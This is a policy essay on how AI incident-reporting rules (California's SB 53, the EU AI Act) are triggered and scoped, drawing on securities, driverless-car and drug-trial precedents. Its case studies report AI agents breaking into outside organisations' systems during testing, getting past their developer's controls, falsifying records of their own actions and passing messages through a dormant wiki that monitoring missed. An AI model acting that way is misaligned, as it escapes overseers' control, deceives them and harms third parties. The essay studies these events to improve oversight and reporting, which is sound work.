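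Every category also requires a frontier model. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models but does not require it.

### Four facts in a report

California's section on incident reports, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the same four facts as New York's form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

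A developer could meet all four requirements like this:

> On 9 March one of our frontier models used deceptive techniques to get around our monitoring. The incident qualifies because it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It was associated with internal use. We have addressed the cause.

An official who read this would not know what the model did, how long it went on, whether anyone outside the company was affected or whether it had happened before. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but does not have to.

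The developer has 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". If the category requires an injury, the 15 days cannot start until the developer knows of one. If the category requires increased catastrophic risk, the developer can argue that it discovered only a strange event on 9 March, and did not discover a critical safety incident until its investigators finished in May. New York's wording leaves less room for this argument because the reporting period starts once the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

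Members of the public can also report incidents to the state. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review the public's.

### The Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, before it was known whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

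Arnold and Llerena analysed the incident under the state laws that month. They found no injury and only limited financial loss, which ruled out three of the categories. For the deception category, they found arguments both for and against each condition being met.

| Condition | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert its controls | The models got around restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them | They may have used every means available without trying to hide anything |
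| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company | The models were taking part in an evaluation at the time |
| The event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The ability to hack without human help makes an AI agent's actions more consequential | The same is true of most improvements in AI, and the event was far from a mass disaster |

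They concluded that it was unclear whether the laws covered the incident, and thought the condition on catastrophic risk the hardest to meet.

The case for deception is now stronger, because a later outside investigation found that the agents had falsified some records of their own activity, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the evaluation condition more broadly than Arnold and Llerena did, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favours the narrower reading, because it excludes only evaluations designed to produce "this behavior", meaning a model deceiving its developer. Under the broader reading, a developer could keep an incident out of the category by calling any internal run an evaluation.

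The condition on catastrophic risk is also less favourable to OpenAI than it first seems. It concerns the chance of a future catastrophe, so the small losses in July do not settle whether it was met. The statute's list of dangerous conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. A lawyer could reasonably argue that seeing a model actually do these things should raise estimates of the risk. Another could reply that, for the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public models have. Both arguments are reasonable, so a reluctant developer would not report an incident that a cautious one would.

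The state took the view that OpenAI's incident was not reportable. In CalMatters' transcript of a hearing on 10 August, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, was asked whether the reporting portal had received anything. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which condition had failed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then described the threshold as death or injury to fifty people or a billion dollars of damage, which is the test for a catastrophe. Neither of them mentioned in that exchange that deception can be reportable without any harm, so the state has not publicly answered the strongest argument for a duty to report.

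Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for crimes any employer could face. If a criminal steals passwords from an AI company's payroll department, an office concerned with catastrophic AI risk has little use for a report. But Snow had told the hearing that the summer's incidents differed from ordinary cyber threats because there was "no attacker". A trigger could cover intrusions by a developer's own model and leave ordinary crimes against the developer to other laws.

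Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would have received under SB 53, which is plausible given the four items on the form. However, Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer that volunteers information may attract more scrutiny than one that stays quiet. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. OpenAI might have faced the investigation and lawsuit anyway, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. Still, a developer whose incident has no outside witness might see OpenAI's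 experience as a reason not to disclose.

### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organisations. Meta also disclosed an incident. Snow said that no existing reporting duty had required the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents.

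Anthropic's cases are easier to exclude from the law's scope than OpenAI's. Guru said that the models had not broken out of a closed test environment, because an outside contractor had left internet access open by mistake. If so, the models did not need to deceive Anthropic to get past its controls. At least one of them was also not a frontier model, so the duty could not have applied to it.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another incident, with an even less obvious victim. For about two months, OpenAI agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, making roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The agents stole nothing, and no one has shown any measurable harm. Mission Local reports that this incident also fell outside SB 53.

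California's annual report on critical safety incidents, which starts in January 2027, covers only incidents that meet the definition, so under the state's reading it will not have to include any of these.

### European law and the same events

The EU's AI Act also relies mainly on harm, but sets a lower bar. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

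- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident does not have to involve at least fifty victims or a billion dollars to be reportable. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer's report must cover possible corrective measures as well as the incident. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW.

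European officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them "bilaterally" of the summer's break-ins before the incidents became public, and that they would see whether to follow up "more formally" (Foo (2026)). The law may not have required the companies to do this. TNW notes that the reporting duty applies to models that a developer has placed on the market, while OpenAI said that an internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The same doubt applies to the agents that took over the wiki. OpenAI filed a report on that incident, but the Commission would not say when it had arrived, and nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to satisfy.

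The European Commission therefore received information that its rules did not clearly require the developer to report. The European definition is broad enough to leave a developer unsure whether it must report. The Commission was about to gain the power to enforce these duties, on 2 August, and an unsure developer has good reason to report to a regulator that will soon be able to fine it. California's definition allowed both the developer and the state to conclude that no report was due.

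### The SEC's rule on cyberattacks

The Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day rule on cyberattacks is the closest working example of a judgement trigger, because the four days begin only when the company decides that an attack is material. To keep companies from putting off that decision, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack. The Commission can enforce that standard, but to show that a company took too long, it must first reconstruct what managers knew and when.

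Most companies have had to comply since December 2023, and at first some reported more than the rule required. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each used the new section of the filing form, though neither had concluded that its attack was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the Commission's division for company filings, asked companies to use a different, general section if they thought an attack was immaterial or had not yet decided. Companies then filed many of their voluntary notices there.

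The change made the filings easier to interpret, because investors could again assume that a company filing under the cyberattack section thought the attack was material. It also made it easier for companies to delay deciding whether an attack was material. A company can file a voluntary notice, which has no required contents, before its four-day deadline starts to run. If it later decides that the attack was material, it must still file under the cyberattack section. An AI reporting form should similarly keep voluntary and compulsory reports separate, but both should include the same basic facts.

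In May 2025, banking associations asked the Commission to withdraw the duty to disclose attacks, arguing among other things that early disclosure could help attackers. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella still described the four-day rule as current law.

State data breach laws use a more factual trigger. According to Merken and Scarcella, all fifty states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. A company can dispute whether someone saw the data, but it doesn't have to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider the breach important.

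### Numbers that firms can stay just below

Companies may adjust a number they report when a small difference in it matters a great deal. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, plotted the earnings of thousands of American companies. If companies reported without regard to zero, about as many should have a small loss as a small profit. Instead, there were unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would otherwise have had a small loss adjusted their earnings to show a profit.

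Later researchers, notably Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton, argued that part of the gap comes from how such studies scale earnings and select companies. The exact share of companies that adjusted their earnings is therefore uncertain, though the incentive to do so is clear.

A reporting rule could create the same problem. If developers had to report only when a model ran outside their control for more than thirty minutes, some would avoid reporting by deciding that engineers had technically regained control after twenty-eight. The billion-dollar threshold leaves even more room for this, because any estimate of the damage from a large cyberattack depends on assumptions, and changing one or two could move it from $1.05 billion to $950 million. A safer rule would require developers to report the event itself and include the number of minutes or the estimated loss. They could still shade the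 figure, but that would no longer remove their duty to report.

### Driverless cars

California has required companies testing driverless cars with a safety driver to report disengagements every year. A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. The car can record the switch, but deciding the reason for it often takes judgement. In its first report, covering late 2014 to November 2015, Google explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and it reported 341 disengagements.

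Google may have classified every one correctly. But another company could use different criteria, and newspapers still ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. Companies could also improve their figures by testing on quiet roads, or by encouraging drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. A similar count for AI, such as how often staff stopped an agent, could discourage them from stopping agents. California's motor vehicle department proposed in 2025 to replace disengagement reports with reports of specified system failures.

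The federal order on crashes, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021, is better designed. It covers crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the thirty seconds before impact. Without the thirty-second window, a company could leave out a crash on the grounds that its system was off at impact. In 2022 NHTSA reported on sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that on average Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact. The order covers such crashes whatever the reason for the handover.

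An AI rule needs a similar look-back period. If an agent starts a harmful process and then shuts down, or hands the task to a less powerful model, the developer should not be able to say that no frontier model was involved.

In June 2025, NHTSA amended its order to give companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, such as those of fully automated vehicles that caused less than $1,000 of damage, and those involving driver assistance that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. This suggests that a new rule could start with a broad factual trigger and later drop the events that turn out to be uninformative. A regulator that starts with a narrow trigger gets no reports of the events it left out, so it can't use reports to learn what it is missing.

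Even a good factual trigger works only if someone detects the fact. Car makers whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data learn of more crashes and so report more, which can make them look worse than makers that collect little data. AI developers have the same problem. TNW reports that none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents on the German wiki. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Rules that require developers to report what they discover must therefore also require them to keep logs and review them, because otherwise the developers with the worst monitoring will report the fewest incidents.

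### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, along with events that cause harm. It lists several uses for such reports, including discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate losses.

The main argument for including them is that warning signs often precede a serious incident. Snow told the August hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and had not fixed the problem before the models reached another company. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. No state law required OpenAI to report these signs to anyone. If it had, officials could have asked how it was responding, though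 nobody knows whether that would have prevented the breach.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable and covering models during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

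### Could too many reports hide the important ones?

The most serious objection comes from research on banks. American banks must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering, and they file millions of these reports a year. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how very high fines for missing a real case can make the reports less useful. A bank knows its customers better than the government does, so investigators can learn from which transactions it chooses to report. When the fines are very high, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything. Its reports then no longer distinguish suspicious transactions from ordinary ones, and investigators can end up knowing less than when they received fewer reports. Takáts suggested reducing the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

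Too many reports can cause a regulator to miss important incidents even if firms report honestly. Suppose ten important AI incidents occur in a year and a state office has time to study fifty reports properly. Under a narrow trigger, firms report two of the ten, and staff study both. Under a broad trigger, firms report nine of the ten, but the office receives 400 reports in total. If staff pick fifty at random, they will study only about one important incident. The broad trigger does better only if it produces fewer than 225 reports, or if staff can tell which ones to read first.

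Sorting the reports changes the result a good deal. Staff could sort them by a few simple questions on the form, such as whether the model reached anyone else's system. If that put eight of the nine important incidents into a group of sixty, and staff picked fifty of those sixty at random, they would study about seven of the important ones. The office would gain from the broad trigger as long as the form's questions separate serious events from trivial ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

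AI developers would also probably file fewer reports than banks, because only a few companies train frontier models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme from September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. Five developers reporting at that rate would produce sixty reports a year. A compulsory scheme would bring in more, since OpenAI chose which events to publish, but a small staff could still manage twice that number.

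The number of reports depends more on how the trigger is worded than on the number of companies. If "near miss" covered every time a model tried something it shouldn't, routine testing could produce thousands of reports a week. A factual trigger, such as an intrusion into a real organisation, can be much narrower. Anthropic's search of 141,000 test logs found three such intrusions, so a duty to report each one would have produced three reports.

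A workable list of facts might include the following events, whether or not anyone suffered harm:

- a model entered a computer, account or network that its developer had not approved for that task;
- an unauthorised person gained access to a frontier model's weights or copied them;
- a model disabled its monitoring or falsified a record of what it had done;
- a model kept working after an authorised person had told it to stop.

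This list would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases. It would probably cover the wiki too, unless OpenAI had approved use of the whole public internet. Developers could exploit that exception by approving everything in advance, so the rule should also cover the use of any system whose owner had not agreed to take part in a test. Agents already working for customers often need to browse the web, so for them the rule could cover only cases in which a model gets past a password or another barrier.

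Routine safety tests need an exemption, because developers deliberately give models the chance to misbehave in artificial settings. California's law exempts evaluations based on what their designers meant to elicit, which invites arguments about intentions. A more factual exemption would apply if everything the model reached had been built for the test. The exemption would end as soon as the model reached a real company's server, whatever the test was for.

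Takáts's point about fines still applies, because a developer that faces a large penalty for every near miss it fails to report will report every odd log entry to be safe. Penalties should be heaviest for concealing a serious event and light for an honest mistake about a borderline one. The form should also ask the developer to rate the event's seriousness, so that officials can use its judgement without relying on it to decide what gets reported.

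### A short notice followed by a fuller report

Officials most need to hear about an incident early, when developers still know little about it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with stopping the incident, a law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials request one. Short notices also help with overload, since officials can read several hundred five-line notices and ask for details on thirty.

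| | First notice | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| **When** | Within 72 hours of learning facts that suggest a listed event | Within 30 days of the notice |
| **Which events** | All on the list | Those that affected an outsider, caused harm or repeated an earlier event; others if officials ask |
| **What the developer decides** | Whether the event happened | What caused it and how serious it was |
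| **Contents** | What happened and when; which model; whether it has stopped; whether it reached an outsider; any earlier similar events | Cause; how and when staff detected it; how long stopping it took; the safeguards in place; when the developer told those affected; what remains unknown; corrective measures |

Most of the fuller report's contents come from questions that Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to answer, including whether the models differed from the public versions and under what conditions OpenAI would restart the tests. The last item in the table follows European practice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson quoted by TNW, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company would take.

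For the payroll break-in, the first notice might be:

> On 9 March, during a test, one of our frontier models entered a supplier's payroll server, which we had not approved for the test. We stopped the test on 10 March and told the supplier that day. The model read some files, but we do not yet know whether it copied any. A similar event on 2 February did not reach an outside company.

An engineer could write this in ten minutes, without deciding whether the model had been deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. An official would probably be most interested in the last sentence, and California does not ask for that information on its form.

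Some details in a notice will turn out to be wrong. The developer should be required to correct them, whereas California only permits amendments, but it should not be penalized for errors it made honestly. A notice should also not count as an admission of fault. According to act legal, the Commission already treats reports of serious incidents this way. This gives lawyers one less reason to delay a notice by arguing over its wording.

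If the fuller second-stage report were due only when officials asked for it, an overworked office might never ask, and developers would learn that a vague notice usually ended the matter. If it were due after every notice, engineers would spend weeks writing up trivial events. The table therefore makes the report automatic for events that affected an outsider, caused harm or had happened before. A developer could still avoid the report by describing a second event as unlike the first. To prevent this, the notice should list every event in the past year that involved the same model or the same failed safeguard, and officials should decide which ones are similar.

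## Who controls the scope of an investigation and what is redacted

Suppose the developer in the payroll example hires outside investigators to write its fuller report. It gives them the logs for 9 and 10 March and asks what the model did on those two days. Their sixty-page report is accurate, but it leaves out the similar event on 2 February because they were asked only about the March dates. It also doesn't explain why nobody acted on the February event, because they were asked only what the model did. A reader could easily conclude that the developer had explained the whole incident.

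Every investigation needs limits, and a firm may have good reasons to keep some findings private. But a firm that sets the limits of an investigation into itself can avoid awkward subjects without writing anything vague or false.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside account of an AI incident so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and published their report on 26 August 2026.

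OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

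The other six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations the day before the agreement. Three subjects from METR's proposal were missing: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the models would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

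OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state on the cover that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

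The investigators took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, to get through the transcripts. They warn that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

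Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they were aware "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They admit that this pressure affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Few investigators are this candid, but readers still can't tell which passages the pressure changed.

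### Choosing the data

OpenAI also chose which transcripts to supply. The investigators began with about 80 and soon had about 285. To check whether these were enough, they randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

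OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time they could identify the writers of 99 of the 100 messages they sampled. Any outside investigator could run a similar check if the firm supplies a second set of records to compare with the first.

The extra data changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues report that they learned only during the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions. Five days earlier, Cal OES had told legislators that the incident was not reportable. The finding bears directly on that view because deception is the only category of incident in California's law that requires no harm. Cal OES may have had other evidence, and the finding might not have changed its view. But without the third visit, the published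 report would have lacked the finding most relevant to that law.

OpenAI deserves credit for that visit. On 3 August the investigators had offered to continue with incomplete data as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI at first accepted. It could have kept to that arrangement, since no law required it to let them in.

### What the two reports covered

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The table compares the coverage of the two.

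| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' behaviour from May, during training | Excluded | Covered |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Covered in depth | Covered |
| Later activity against OpenAI's own systems | Excluded | Covered |
| Instructions given to the agents | Summarised | Exact prompt left out |
| How staff responded to early warnings | Excluded | Main events listed; a review of the response process left for later |
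| Plans for preventing a repeat | Excluded | Covered |

The two reports together cover much more than either alone, but they explain little about what people at OpenAI decided. OpenAI says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. It does not explain why they thought it was safe to continue. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

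In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted the missing prompt and found OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's slightly shorter one, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), complained that OpenAI had mostly left the important questions unanswered, especially those about decision-making and safety culture. He was far more impressed by the 91-page outside report.

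OpenAI controlled the dates, the questions, the redactions and whether the investigators would be invited back, so some critics refused to call that report independent. Still, it hardly reads like a cover-up, because it disclosed more about the agents' misconduct than OpenAI's own report did. OpenAI's terms seem to have limited which questions the investigators answered more than how frankly they answered them. A narrow scope also helped them publish within seven weeks of the break-in, while other developers could still learn from it.

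Public authorities do not need OpenAI to agree to their questions. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. The seven agreed questions did not cover that decision. After California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Subpoenas can cover subjects a firm would rather leave out, but they arrive months later, and the public may never see the answers.

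### A crash report that left out the dragging

A firm can also mislead by ending its account too early. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

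Cruise had video of the whole event and tried to play it in meetings with officials the next day. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Although Cruise paid for this inquiry, it covered the decisions of Cruise's managers. OpenAI excluded its own managers' decisions from METR and Redwood's investigation.

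On its form, NHTSA asks for an account of what happened before, during and after a crash, so Cruise could not argue that the dragging fell outside the report's scope. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Cruise also settled with California's Public Utilities Commission for $112,500.

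These payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them three weeks after the crash, citing safety and misrepresentation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

California's AI incident form requires only a short and plain statement. A developer that described a model's break-in accurately but left out what the model did afterwards would have a better defence than Cruise had. The form could prevent this by requiring an account of what happened from the earliest known warning until the developer contained the incident.

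### Tesla's missing narratives

NHTSA publishes data from the crash reports it receives under its 2021 order. Each report includes a narrative of how the crash happened, which the company can mark as confidential business information. In the data published during 2025, Waymo's narratives were readable, while Tesla's were redacted. The public could see when and roughly where a Tesla had crashed and how badly people were hurt, but often could not tell whether the technology was at fault.

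The June 2025 amendment to the order still lets companies claim confidentiality for the narrative. NHTSA gets the full text and can still investigate, but the redactions prevent outside researchers from checking its work or comparing Tesla with its competitors.

Tesla argued in court in 2025 that competitors could use crash details to assess how well each version of its software worked. That is probably true, but safety researchers want the details for the same reason. Some facts in a crash report's narrative are also much more sensitive than others. A software version number might help a competitor, but it's hard to see how one would benefit from learning that a car turned left in front of a cyclist. NHTSA could reduce the conflict by putting the sensitive details in separate fields and publishing the rest of the narrative.

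American law has made confidentiality claims easier to sustain. Many courts used to require the government to show that releasing a company's information would cause substantial competitive harm before withholding it under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped this requirement. Information can now qualify as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, so a company strengthens its claim by routinely keeping such information secret.

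### Tamiflu and the full study reports

In medicine, a reader can learn much more about a drug trial from the full report than from a journal article. The clinical study report that a drug company writes for regulators after a trial may run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the methods and detailed tables of results. A journal article about the same trial might be ten pages long.

Many governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu, hoping it would reduce serious complications and hospital admissions. A 2003 analysis of ten company trials supported that hope, but only two of the ten had appeared in full in journals. In 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the underlying data. Roche released the full study reports in 2013, after years of negotiation and public pressure.

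The resulting Cochrane review, published in 2014, analysed twenty Tamiflu trials. The drug shortened symptoms in adults from about 7 days to 6.3, and caused more nausea and vomiting. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. The study reports also let them examine how the trials had defined pneumonia and other complications, a level of detail that journal articles rarely have room for. Many of the trials had not diagnosed these complications consistently.

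The release did not settle the argument. A 2015 analysis in *The Lancet*, indirectly funded by Roche, used data on individual patients and found fewer hospital admissions among those who actually had influenza. The two teams disagreed partly about which patients to count. But doctors could now see what the disagreement was about, which they could not have seen from the 2003 analysis.

In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. A company can propose to black out commercially confidential passages, but it must justify each one, and the agency decides. In the policy's first year of operation, the agency rejected about three quarters of these proposals, and about one page in 10,000 contained a commercial redaction.

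The rejections suggest that companies ask for more secrecy than they can justify when someone checks. AI developers might deserve to have more of their requests granted, because a patent protects a drug after publication, but a training method is often valuable only while competitors don't know it. Checking also takes a lot of staff time. The agency suspended most publication in 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in 2023.

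### What California lets a developer remove

Under SB 53, a developer can redact its published framework and transparency reports when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

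The law does not require the developer to send the unredacted text to the state. Nobody outside the company reviews a redaction before publication, and an official who wanted to see the missing text would first need a reason to investigate. The developer can also describe a redaction so broadly that readers learn little. For example, "We removed commercially sensitive information about testing" could refer to a supplier's name or a failed test.

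The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out words that expressed uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so readers got a firmer answer than Anthropic itself had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the passage. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

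They learned about the uncertainty because METR had read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR published a larger study of Anthropic on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen people. METR was not paid but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions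 about risk.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason could be about safety as well as commercial interest, because Ding's model of racing implies that competitors can speed up when they learn that a rival is ahead. But the study was about how fast Anthropic was advancing, so a broad version of this argument could justify removing almost any of the evidence.

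METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned readers that most of the best evidence was missing from its account of the Anthropic study, but said that little important evidence was missing from its account of the OpenAI investigation. Readers of either report can therefore judge how much they must rely on METR's word.

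### Evidence that nobody has to keep

SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover the test logs, models' written reasoning or staff messages that an investigator would need after an incident. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

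Other laws fill part of this gap. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence. But a developer may expect neither an investigation nor a lawsuit over an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. A developer that routinely deletes test logs after sixty days could lose the evidence before anyone realises something went wrong. Anthropic was able to search 141,000 old test logs for break-ins only because it had kept them.

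The investigation at OpenAI ran into several gaps in the evidence:

- OpenAI reports that it took a compromised system offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. It told the investigators that switching to a fresh system on 6 July had erased the agents' earlier messages. Both statements can be true if the old storage still holds copies, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.
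- Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the system had reset.
- OpenAI collected the main set of messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

None of these gaps suggests that OpenAI deliberately destroyed evidence. Engineers were trying to stop an incident, and switching to a fresh system is often the safest way to do that. With a preservation rule, they would have known what to copy first.

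For decades, US aircraft operators have had to preserve the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records after an accident until the National Transportation Safety Board takes or releases them. But when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, investigators lost the cockpit voice recording because the recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and nobody stopped it in time. A duty to preserve evidence after an incident therefore also requires a minimum retention period for routine records, so that they still exist when the duty begins.

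Storage space should rarely prevent developers from keeping logs of AI tests. If 50,000 agents each produce ten million tokens of text, at about four characters per token, the total is roughly two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Images and copies of whole systems take more space, and logs that contain customers' conversations raise privacy problems, so the longest retention periods could apply only to internal tests of frontier models, with perhaps a year for other records. Once a developer learned of a possible incident, it would have to keep everything relevant until the state lifted that requirement. It should store the logs where the models under test cannot change them.

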